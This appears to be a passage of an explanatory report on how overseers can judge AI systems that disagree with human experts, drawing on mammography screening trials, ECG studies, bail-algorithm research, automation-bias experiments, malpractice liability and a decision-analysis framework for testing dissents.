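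Each alert contradicted only one radiologist. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers found after alerts would otherwise have gone undetected, but the second reader might have caught some of them. A comparison with women screened without AI suggests that most would have been missed without it. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, a difference of 1.0 (95% interval 0.3 to 1.7). The 204 cancers come to 0.8 per 1,000, which is close to that difference.

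That comparison depends heavily on the adjustment because examinations weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers learned of this during the study and changed their analysis to correct for it, which doubled the difference from about 0.5 to 1.0 per 1,000. The 9% doesn't need this correction, but it covers only the examinations that radiologists chose to read with AI. It also pools results from several versions of the AI, which Vara updated three times during the study. Some of the paper's authors were Vara employees.

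### The women nobody examined

Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and another 536 that they accepted led to no recall. Those 1,692 women count as healthy in the 9% figure only because nobody examined them further. This is *verification bias*, which arises when the opinions being studied affect whose true condition gets checked. If 5% of the 1,692 had cancer, the software's accuracy on dissents would be 13%. Counting only the recalled women gives 38%, which is too high because radiologists recalled the cases that worried them most. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine the rejected alerts once two to three years of follow-up are available.

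Norwegian records show how much difference such follow-up can make. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) studied 487,118 women whose mammograms two radiologists had read without AI. In 35,818 cases, only one radiologist was suspicious, and a conference decided whether to recall the woman. These recalls found 697 cancers, so the suspicious radiologist was right at least 1.9% of the time. Of the 27,008 women who were not recalled, 97 were diagnosed with breast cancer before their next screening and 243 at that screening.

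Counting the later cancers as well raises the share from 1.9% to 2.9%. Some of those cancers may have been new, or in a different part of the breast, so the true figure probably lies in between. When a conference dismissed the original suspicion, the women still had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer, compared with women whom both radiologists had passed.

A recall doesn't settle the matter completely either. Of the 911 interval cancers in the Norwegian data, 59 were in women the programme had recalled and then cleared.

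### Rarer dissents were right more often

*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) describes how four sites in Hungary used AI to recheck mammograms that two radiologists had already cleared. When the software flagged a mammogram, another experienced radiologist looked at the marked areas and decided whether to recall the woman. In an extended pilot and seven months of routine use, the software flagged 2,210 of 25,065 examinations. The reviewers recalled 70 women, and 24 had cancer.

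The team also calculated that with a stricter threshold, the software would have raised 731 flags and still found 21 of the 24 cancers. The other three came from the 1,479 weaker flags. Reviewers may have taken the stronger flags more seriously, but that can't explain the whole difference, because among the women they recalled, 21 of 38 with strong flags had cancer, compared with three of 32 with weak ones.

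The table sets these figures beside those from the other studies, including the German one in which software acted as a third reader.

| Who dissented | Share of all examinations | Dissents | Cancers found | Share of dissents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM software, against one radiologist | 0.9% | 2,233 | 204 | 9.1% |
| Hungarian software, stricter threshold, against two | 2.9% | 731 | 21 | 2.9% |
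| German third-reader software, against two | 5.6% | 861 | 10 | 1.2% |
| Norwegian radiologist, against another | 7.4% | 35,818 | 697 | 1.9% |
| Hungarian software, looser threshold, against two | 8.8% | 2,210 | 24 | 1.1% |

Software systems that dissented less often were more often right when they did. The programmes differ in too many ways for the rows to prove this, but the two Hungarian rows describe the same software and the same women. Forecasting models mostly became less reliable the further they moved from the market, so an overseer can't assume that either pattern holds for a new system. A fixed threshold also doesn't guarantee a fixed rate of dissent, as the London screening services discovered when their software began flagging far more women than expected.

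Stricter thresholds catch fewer of the cancers that radiologists miss, most of which never trigger a sharp dissent. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) examined the earlier mammograms of Norwegian women who later had interval cancers. Only 8.1% of those cancers had AI scores in the top 1%, and 38% had scores in the top 10%. The absence of an AI alarm is therefore weak evidence that the radiologists missed nothing.

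The false alarms also had a typical appearance. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 mammograms from women who stayed free of breast cancer for up to six years, though two AI models had both placed the images in their top 5% for risk. About 70% of the marked areas contained only calcifications, small calcium deposits that are usually harmless. None contained a mass with spiky edges, the most common feature in a matching set of 120 cancers.

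Reviewers who could compare these false alarms with the woman's earlier mammograms rated 93% of them as normal, compared with 58% for reviewers who could not. Both groups knew in advance that none of the women had cancer, which must have made the alarms easier to dismiss. Comparison with earlier images therefore seems to be one way radiologists can justify rejecting an alert. Agreement between two AI models did not prevent any of these 120 errors.

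### An MRI regardless of the radiologist's opinion

Radiologists decided which dissents deserved further examination in PRAIM and the Hungarian programme, but not in ScreenTrustMRI, a trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. *Forskningsrapport* (Strand, 2026), a report to the Swedish charity that helped fund the work, includes the trial's first results, which appeared in 2024.

The researchers ran their software on the mammograms of 59,354 women. They then invited 3,821 women whom the radiologists had cleared but whose software scores were in the top 6.9%. Of these, 1,315 agreed to take part, and the researchers offered an MRI scan to 663 of them, chosen at random. They found 36 cancers among the 559 women who had the scan, a rate of 6.4%.

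This is about five times the yield of the German third-reader study, although the software there flagged a similar share of women. The systems differed, and an MRI scan can reveal cancers that a mammogram can't show. The second difference matters when checking a dissent, because the German conference began by looking again at the same images. If dense tissue hides a tumour, a second look will often miss it too.

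The software also looks better than it was because MRI finds cancers that ordinary screening misses. An earlier study that gave MRI scans to women at average risk found cancer in 2.3% of examinations. By that standard, the software's selection raised the yield almost threefold, to 6.4%. Comparing 6.4% with the rate for ordinary screening, which finds cancer in about 0.6% of women, would misleadingly suggest a tenfold increase in risk. Selecting women by breast density, the traditional method, produced a yield of 1.65% in a Dutch trial. All these comparisons are between separate studies, and only a third of the invited women took part in the Swedish one. Those who did may have had a higher risk than those who declined.

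The software's score combined visible signs of cancer, the woman's underlying risk, and how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour, so a high score did not always mean that the software had detected one. In 16 of the 36 cancers, the risk or hiding component was higher than the one for visible signs. The radiologists may have read those mammograms correctly, but the high scores were a reason to doubt that a clear mammogram was good enough evidence for those women.

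### Results for whole screening programmes

American programmes normally have one radiologist read each mammogram, so there is no second reader to catch a mistake. Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, report on ASSURE, a study in which AI software selected cases for a second opinion. At 109 sites in four states, the first radiologist could see the AI's rating. If the score was above a threshold and the radiologist still didn't recall the woman, a breast imaging specialist reviewed the case. If the specialist also found the mammogram suspicious, they told the first radiologist, who made the final decision.

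Specialists reviewed 16,763 of 208,891 examinations, or 8%. The programme found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, up from 4.6 before the change, while recalls rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Compared with the earlier rates, that is about 207 more cancers found and about 1,250 more recalls. Even if specialist reviews had found all the extra cancers, only 1.2% of the reviewed dissents would have led to an extra cancer being found. Some of the gain probably came from the AI's help to the first radiologist, but the study can't separate that effect from the effect of the reviews.

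ASSURE compared two periods, September 2021 to May 2022 and August to December 2022, so anything else that changed between them could have affected the results. The gain remained after adjusting for age, race, breast density and the individual radiologist. Seven of the nine authors worked for DeepHealth, which makes the software.

A randomised trial avoids comparing different periods or self-selected cases. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. The other group had ordinary double reading.

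Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed by the end of the two-year follow-up, compared with 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced them. These results support using the whole package of AI assistance, but they don't measure how often radiologists were right to accept or reject an individual mark.

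### False alarms that preceded disease

Some dissents look wrong because the follow-up is too short. BRAIx, an Australian program that estimates cancer risk from mammograms, gave its highest scores to 2% of the women whom screening had cleared. Nearly one in ten of those women were diagnosed with cancer within four years, according to the University of Melbourne's *Australian AI model estimates risk of breast cancer within next four years*.

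Even when a cancer follows a high AI score, the AI may have marked the wrong place. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* (2024) examined 120 interval cancers in Norway whose earlier mammograms had received the highest AI score. In 93 of them, or 78%, the AI had marked the place where doctors later found the tumour. In the other 27, the marks didn't match the cancer. Radiologists who reviewed the images judged that 25 of the 120 cancers had been both correctly marked and possibly visible to a human reader.

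In cardiology, doctors use ultrasound to measure the *ejection fraction*, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pushes out with each beat. In *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (2019), Attia, Kapa and colleagues trained an AI to detect a low ejection fraction from an electrocardiogram, a cheap recording of the heart's electrical activity. Patients whom the AI flagged despite a normal ultrasound counted as false positives, but they later developed a low ejection fraction at about four times the rate of patients whom both tests had cleared.

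König, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, tested a different AI at a hospital in Leipzig and found almost the same ratio, 4.04. But only 9% of the patients with a high score and a normal ultrasound developed a weak heart during follow-up, compared with about 2% of those with a low score. The other 91% had not developed one by their next scan, typically about a year later. These figures may again be affected by verification bias, because they cover only patients who had a second ultrasound, and doctors may have ordered it because they were already worried.

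*Artificial intelligence analysis of the single-lead ECG predicts long-term clinical outcomes* (Alrumayh, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), a London study, reduced that problem by checking the medical records of all 1,007 of its patients after two years. Among patients with a normal ejection fraction, 27.2% of those the AI had rated as having a weak heart died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a hospital stay for heart failure, compared with 11.9% of the rest. The ratio of the two groups' rates over time was 2.5, but it fell to 1.7 after adjustment for age, kidney disease and other conditions, so a large part of the warning reflected information the patient's doctor could already have known.

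For these patients, the AI was wrong about the ejection fraction at the time but right that they were in more danger than the ultrasound suggested. An overseer who checks only the ejection fraction will therefore underrate the system. Counting any later bad outcome will overrate it, because many elderly heart patients fall ill within a few years whatever the AI predicted. Overseers can avoid both mistakes by choosing the outcome and the follow-up period before they look at the records.

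### Cancers that would never have caused harm

The main objection to counting these dissents as successes is *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. A biopsy will confirm such a cancer, so the software will get credit for a correct dissent. But the woman may have surgery and radiotherapy she didn't need, and she would have been better off if everyone had trusted the radiologist who read her mammogram as normal.

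The concern is greatest for ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. Some cases become invasive and others never do. In PRAIM, 61 of the 204 cancers found after alerts (30%) were DCIS, compared with 17% of the cancers in the group screened without AI. Excluding the DCIS cases would lower the share of correct alerts from 9.1% to 6.4%. In the adjusted comparison between the groups, DCIS accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000, which could be due to chance.

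Disagreements between radiologists show a similar pattern. In the Norwegian records, DCIS made up 25% of the cancers that only one radiologist had suspected and 16% of those that both had. The disputed invasive tumours were also smaller. Cancers that radiologists disagree about tend to be at an earlier stage, so a high share of DCIS doesn't by itself show that the software is especially prone to flagging harmless disease. It does mean that the average disputed cancer is probably less dangerous than the average undisputed one.

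The Swedish trial offers a rough check. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts for the two groups, which were almost equal in size:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than ordinary screening but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the extra cancers would all otherwise have appeared within two years, these two numbers would be about the same. The difference of 65 could reflect slow cancers that ordinary screening would have found in the next round, cancers that would never have caused harm, or, in part, chance.

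Overdiagnosis would also inflate the trial's main result, because each harmless cancer that screening finds is added to both the cancers detected and the total. In the worst case, where all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would cut the detection rate with AI from 80.5% to 77%, about halfway to the 73.8% achieved without AI. However, Gommers and colleagues found that the improvement held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were mostly adding harmless DCIS.

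ScreenTrustMRI can test the question more directly, because 652 women with equally high scores were randomly assigned to have no MRI. If the 36 cancers were dangerous, a similar number should gradually appear among those women, often at a later stage. The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers in each group after 27 months, defined as interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes. Strand wrote on 13 April 2026 that his team had submitted those results for publication that day. The results may still not answer the question for the slowest tumours, which can take much longer than 27 months to cause symptoms.

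## How well do people judge when to overrule a system?

In most of these screening programmes, radiologists could reject the software's warnings, and it takes years of follow-up to learn how many cancers they dismissed. Researchers elsewhere have measured more directly whether people overrule systems on the right cases. They found that people both override good advice for poor reasons and follow bad advice they had the means to reject.

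### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

The broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because the observer is sure of it, it makes the outcome nearly certain, and the formula doesn't account for it, since broken legs are too rare for the formula's makers to have included them. The pump running near the borehole is a similar reason, because the hydrologists knew about it and the AI's survey data didn't show it. An expert's feeling that the system's answer looks wrong is not this kind of reason, because it adds no fact that the system lacked.

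Meehl didn't think cases that justify overruling a formula were common. In 1954 he reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas did at least as well in every one. In a 1989 review, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula found too many exceptions and did worse than the formula alone.

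Suppose, for example, that a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Ten of its 100 errors are real broken-leg cases. An observer spots all ten, but also overrides 50 other predictions for reasons that seem just as good but are unrelated to the outcome. The formula was right in about 45 of those 50. The observer corrects the ten broken-leg cases and five others by luck, but gets 45 wrong that the formula had right, and ends up with about 870 right. If every case matters equally, overriding is worthwhile only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, so this observer could make only about a dozen groundless overrides alongside the ten good ones before doing worse than the formula.

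The lesson is weaker for sharp dissents. Groundless overrides cause many errors in this example because the formula is right in nine out of ten of the cases concerned. If a system is right in only three of its ten sharpest dissents, an expert who rejects all ten for bad reasons will still be right seven times.

### Sixty-two bail judges

The best field evidence on overrides comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

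Comparing the judges with the algorithm is hard because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. To estimate this, the researchers relied on defendants being assigned to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone and others far fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score, which let them compare a judge who released, say, 85% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 85% whom the algorithm rated least risky. Because the release rates are the same, a judge counts as mistaken for detaining the wrong people, but not merely for being stricter than the algorithm's designers.

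About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. The judges detained about one defendant in six, and 15.9% of those they released missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

These figures depend on the extrapolation, and the 69% has a standard error of 14 points. The 90% is firmer. When the team extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed extreme values for everyone beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

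The remaining 10% or so beat the algorithm, and their success doesn't seem to be luck. A judge who looked one point worse than the algorithm in the earlier half of their cases was on average 0.69 points worse in the later half. More and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on paper. Experience, politics and a law degree didn't predict skill. Only a police career did, with former officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the more skilled group.

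The two groups seem to differ in how they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which somebody on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. One defendant's arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant, but it is vivid, and they treated it as a reason to overrule the algorithm, like a broken leg.

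The groups are less distinct than these contrasts suggest. Estimates for individual judges were so noisy that the team counted anyone with more than a 10% chance of beating the algorithm as "high-skill". That group probably includes many judges who don't beat it.

These judges also had little chance to notice real exceptions. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. Experts who examine a patient or visit a site may notice more. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases, so the study mostly covers everyday disagreement. Its results are a good reason for an organisation to record how each person's overrides turn out, but they don't show what an overseer should do in a case where all 62 judges would have disagreed with the algorithm.

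### Heart attacks that nobody tested for

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, studied a decision where experts had much more information. They used records of 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital to train a model that predicts whether a test for a blocked heart artery will find something to treat. They compared its predictions with the doctors' choices on visits kept out of the training data. The doctors hadn't seen the predictions, so when they disagreed with the model, they weren't strictly overriding it.

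Many of the tests were close to useless. Among the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. The disagreement over whether these patients needed testing is easy to settle because their test results are known.

The opposite disagreement is more like the one an overseer faces. Doctors tested only 38% of the patients in the model's highest risk band. If the model was right about the high-risk patients who went untested, testing them would have found 2,738 blockages, ten times as many as the doctors found in that part of the data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider this implausible, and they could show one reason why. The doctors had relevant information from electrocardiograms (ECGs), which the main model didn't use. Among patients whose ECGs were available, adding them to the model lowered the predicted risk for 97.5%,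 including every untested patient in the highest-risk group.

The doctors had also missed many patients. Cardiac guidelines call for considering a test when the chance of a serious heart problem or death within 30 days is above 2%. Among untested patients in the top two of ten risk bands, the rate was 8.3%. Leaving some of these patients untested could have been right, since they might have been too frail to treat. But a doctor who suspects a heart attack at all will order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless, even for a patient too ill for surgery. High-risk patients who received neither the test nor an ECG still had a rate of 4.3%. It seems that the doctors had never thought of the risk, rather than weighing it and rejecting it.

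Differences between hospital shifts provide a further check, because some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and which team a patient met depended largely on when they arrived. Arriving on a shift that tested more made no detectable difference to survival for patients overall. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, arriving on the shifts that tested most rather than least cut the chance of dying within a year by 2.6 percentage points, or about a third. This assumes that the shifts differed in little else that affects survival. The patients, at least, looked similar across shifts.

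The model's predictions were too extreme but still useful, much like Claude's when it disagreed with prediction markets. A hospital would have tested far too many people if it had always followed the model, but relying only on its doctors would have missed patients who later died.

The doctors' mistakes differed somewhat from the ones Meehl would have expected. Their decisions best matched a simple model with 49 variables, whereas the best simple model of actual risk used 224. They gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, but otherwise weighted the facts they considered fairly well. They also ignored many small clues that together mattered a lot. An expert may therefore find no single fact that strongly supports an AI's dissent, even when a hundred minor facts together do.

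### Advice from far away

Psychologists have studied how people respond to distant opinions in simpler settings. In Yaniv (2004), *Receiving Other People's Advice*, students guessed the dates of historical events, saw another student's guess and then gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for accuracy. If *i* is the initial guess, *a* the advice and *f* the final answer, the weight given to the advice is

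weight = (*f* − *i*)/(*a* − *i*)

In the first experiment, students moved on average 27% of the way from their own guess toward the advice they saw, a weight of 0.27. The advice came from students much like them, so they should have moved about halfway. One sample question asks when the Suez Canal opened. With a weight of 0.27, someone who first guessed 1905 and then saw the advice 1830 would settle on 1885. Moving halfway would have given 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct answer, 1869. Students who knew more gave advice less weight, and all students tended to give it less weight the further it was from their own guess.

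Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, refined this finding in six experiments. Yaniv had sorted advice into near, intermediate and far, which could hide differences within each group. Using a continuous measure of distance, they found that people also gave little weight to very near advice, mostly because they saw no reason to change an answer that was almost confirmed, though they did become more confident in it. Distant advice got less weight but still moved people's estimates further. For example, someone who gives 40% weight to advice 10 years away moves four years, while someone who gives 20% weight to advice 40 years away moves eight.

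Discounting advice that is far from one's own estimate can be rational. *Why Do People Give Less Weight to Advice the Further It Is* shows that it follows from ordinary statistical reasoning if people know their own competence better than the adviser's. Suppose a hydrologist's own estimates have a typical error of 1 metre, and a new adviser is equally likely to be just as good or to make errors ten times as large. If the adviser's answer is 1 metre away from the hydrologist's, the hydrologist should give it 43% of the weight. If it is 4 metres away, the adviser is probably the less accurate kind, and the weight should fall to 7%.

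The same habit is a mistake when the adviser's record is well known. In the earlier example of an AI that malfunctions 2% of the time, the right weight for its answer was still 44% at 4 metres away and fell to 3% only at about 6 metres. Someone who treats a well-tested system as if its record were unknown will start discounting its answers too early. The argument also assumes that people judge their own competence correctly, which a panel with a shared blind spot fails to do.

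In most of these experiments, people weighed one adviser's opinion against their own. Harries, Yaniv and Harvey found in *Combining advice* that people also discount an extreme opinion when they see it among several others. People are likely to discount an AI that disagrees with a whole panel too.

### Going along with a wrong answer

Even so, doctors often fail to dismiss an AI that is plainly wrong, a tendency known as *automation bias*. The physician Azra Bihorac describes several relevant trials in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026).

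In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 American states to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 11.3 percentage points less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI than when they worked unaided. Some also saw which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on, which should have helped them notice the bias but recovered little of the lost accuracy.

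A more recent trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, in Lahore, tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the AI's six suggestions. In one case, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew worse during the day and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of nerves and muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal disease, and cited muscle test results that the doctors had not been given.

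The doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with accurate advice. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases differed by about 23 points on average. But both groups had an AI to consult, so the difference combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the lost benefit of three correct ones. Jabbour's comparison with unaided clinicians is better evidence of harm. We also can't tell from the trial whether the course helped, because all the doctors took it.

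Disliking AI doesn't seem to protect people much from following its wrong advice either. *Would Your Doctor Take AI's Advice?* summarises an older experiment in which 138 radiologists and 127 less specialised doctors diagnosed chest X-rays with advice that was sometimes wrong. The radiologists rated advice as worse when they believed it came from an AI, but both groups did better when the advice was accurate, whoever they thought had given it. With inaccurate advice, 27% of the radiologists and 41% of the others gave a wrong diagnosis, though some would have done so without it.

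Doctors could record their own view before seeing the AI's, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. According to Bihorac, 48 physicians in one experiment listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. In another trial, with 70 physicians, reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the physician did, a difference that could be due to chance.

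The order did affect how informative the AI's agreement was. When the AI had seen a physician's three suggested diagnoses, its own answer included all three 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. The analysis was exploratory and covered 58 exchanges, but the gap is large. An overseer should give little weight to a system's agreement with experts if it has already read their verdict. Dissent from a system that tends to repeat what it has read is more surprising and probably deserves a closer look.

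Judges override too much and doctors too little, but these findings don't conflict. The settings differ, and the trials exaggerate how often advice is wrong, since Qazi's team planted errors in half of the cases. Both groups also had trouble telling good advice from bad, and people who have that trouble will both reject good advice and follow bad advice. Telling them to trust the system more will reduce the first mistake and increase the second. Mullainathan and Obermeyer noticed the same tradeoff in testing. Shifts that tested less avoided more useless tests but also missed more patients who needed one.

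### Blame for disagreeing

People who overrule a system also have to think about who will be blamed. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. A recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed decisions in Kentucky even when the risk predictions stayed the same, so the judges weren't simply learning about risk. Albright argues that following a recommendation partly protects a judge from blame if the defendant goes on to commit a crime.

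Public scrutiny also pushes judges to follow harsh recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra compliance protected the judges politically but did very little for the public.

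Doctors may soon face similar pressure from the courts. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock malpractice trials run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered permanent damage. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In another, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. When an AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7% sided against the radiologist. In both cases, jurors were more lenient when the AI had also missed the problem.

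An AI warning is evidence, so it is reasonable, up to a point, to expect more explanation from a radiologist who ignores one. But courts see a very unrepresentative sample of disagreements. In PRAIM, a large German screening study, about nine in ten alerts led to no cancer diagnosis. A woman whose radiologist correctly dismisses an alert has no reason to sue, so juries see only the cases where the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong.

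Fear of such a trial makes a doctor accept an AI's warning at a lower chance of disease. Suppose a follow-up test costs $1,000, including its risks, and catching the disease early is worth $50,000 to the patient. The test is worth doing if the chance of disease is above 1,000/50,000, or 2%. If missing the disease after an AI warning would also cost the doctor $150,000, a doctor who counts both losses will order the test above 1,000/(50,000 + 150,000), or 0.5%. Patients whose risk is between 0.5% and 2% will then have tests that do them more harm than good. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which adds expense and anxiety. It would also make the records less informative, because an overseer could no longer assume that a doctor who accepted a warning found it convincing.

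According to *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), the American Medical Association wants new laws to shield doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the doctor used it as intended. Depending on the wording, these laws could make the imbalance worse by protecting doctors who follow a wrong answer but not those who reject a right one, because in the second case the AI did not injure the patient.

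Bernstein's team found that checking the AI's results a second time may reduce a doctor's legal risk, if the doctor has time. They also found that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after hearing the AI's error rate. The most useful figure to give jurors would be the system's accuracy when it dissents. If they knew that nine in ten alerts like this one led to no cancer diagnosis, they could judge much better whether a careful radiologist might have dismissed the alert.

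## How can an overseer check a dissent, and when is it worth the cost?

A radiologist who receives an alert only has to decide whether the woman needs another examination, not whether she has cancer. Similarly, many overseers can often spend time or money to find out more before they accept or reject a sharp dissent.

Suppose a dissent has a 6% chance of being right. Acting on it gains 100 if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, and a conclusive test costs 1. The overseer has three options:

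- acting at once is worth 0.06 × 100 − 0.94 × 10 = −3.4;
- ignoring the dissent is worth 0;
- testing first, and acting only if the test confirms the dissent, is worth 0.06 × 100 − 1 = +5.

The dissent is very probably wrong, yet testing is the best choice. Over 100 such dissents, the tests would cost 100 and find about six correct dissents worth 600. The best choice changes with the numbers:

| Change to the example | Act at once | Ignore | Test first |
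|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.4 | 0 | **5** |
| Dissent is 0.5% likely to be right | −9.45 | **0** | −0.5 |
| Dissent is 95% likely to be right | **94.5** | 0 | 94 |
| Test costs 7 | −3.4 | **0** | −1 |
| Acting wrongly loses only 0.5 | **5.53** | 0 | 5 |

In the last row, the overseer should act on the dissent without testing it, even though it is 94% likely to be wrong, because acting on a wrong dissent costs less than the test.

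Let *p* be the chance that the dissent is right, *G* the gain from acting on it if it is right, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of the test. Testing is better than ignoring the dissent if *pG* > *c*, and better than acting on it at once if (1 − *p*)*L* > *c*. In the original example, testing is best whenever *p* is between 1% and 90%. This wide range helps an overseer who has seen too few dissents to estimate *p* precisely. Three correct dissents out of ten left the true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and testing is best throughout that range.

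### Imperfect tests, permanent actions and urgent decisions

Most tests make mistakes. Suppose this one is positive for 80% of correct dissents and 10% of wrong ones. A positive result raises the chance that the dissent is right from 6% to 34%, and a negative one lowers it to 1.4%. Without further tests, acting on the dissent is worthwhile if that chance is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), about 9%, so the overseer should act after a positive result and ignore the dissent after a negative one. The test is now worth 2.86 instead of 5.

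If the test came back positive for 60% of correct dissents and 50% of wrong ones, a positive result would raise the chance that the dissent is correct to only 7%. The overseer would ignore the dissent whatever the result, so the test would waste money.

A mistake is usually worse when the action can't be undone. If acting wrongly loses 1,000 instead of 10, acting at once is worth −934, but a conclusive test is still worth 5 because it keeps the overseer from acting on a wrong dissent. The imperfect test becomes useless, because a positive result gives only a 34% chance that the dissent is right and acting would require 91%. To be worth running, the test would have to come back positive for fewer than 0.4% of wrong dissents, down from 10%. An overseer considering surgery or demolition therefore needs a much more accurate test than one considering a second scan.

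Waiting can do permanent damage too. If the delay for a conclusive test halves the gain to 50, testing is worth only 2, and if it cuts the gain to 15, testing is slightly worse than ignoring the dissent. When there is no time to test, the overseer should ignore this dissent unless a partial measure is available. If a precaution secures 60 of the 100 when the dissent is right and loses 2 when it is wrong, it is worth 1.72. For example, a hospital that can't wait for a scan might move a patient to a monitored bed without starting the treatment that the AI's diagnosis would require.

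### What each check relies on

The available checks differ in how far the overseer has to trust the system. The table starts with those that require the least trust.

| Check | What the overseer relies on | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A proof or program that can be verified | The checking software and the wording of the claim | A correct answer to a slightly different question |
| A new measurement | The instrument | Anything the instrument can't detect |
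| An independent expert who has seen neither answer | The expert's training | An error that the whole profession shares |
| A rerun with cleaned or altered inputs | The system's response to the changes | A misleading pattern in the training data |
| The system's own explanation | The system | Any mistake that sounds convincing |

A good measurement gives different results depending on who is right. If hydrologists put the water table at 40 metres and the AI puts it at 50, a 45-metre borehole will settle the dispute, since it will hit water if the hydrologists are right and stay dry if the AI is. Repeating the survey with the same instrument might only repeat the same fault.

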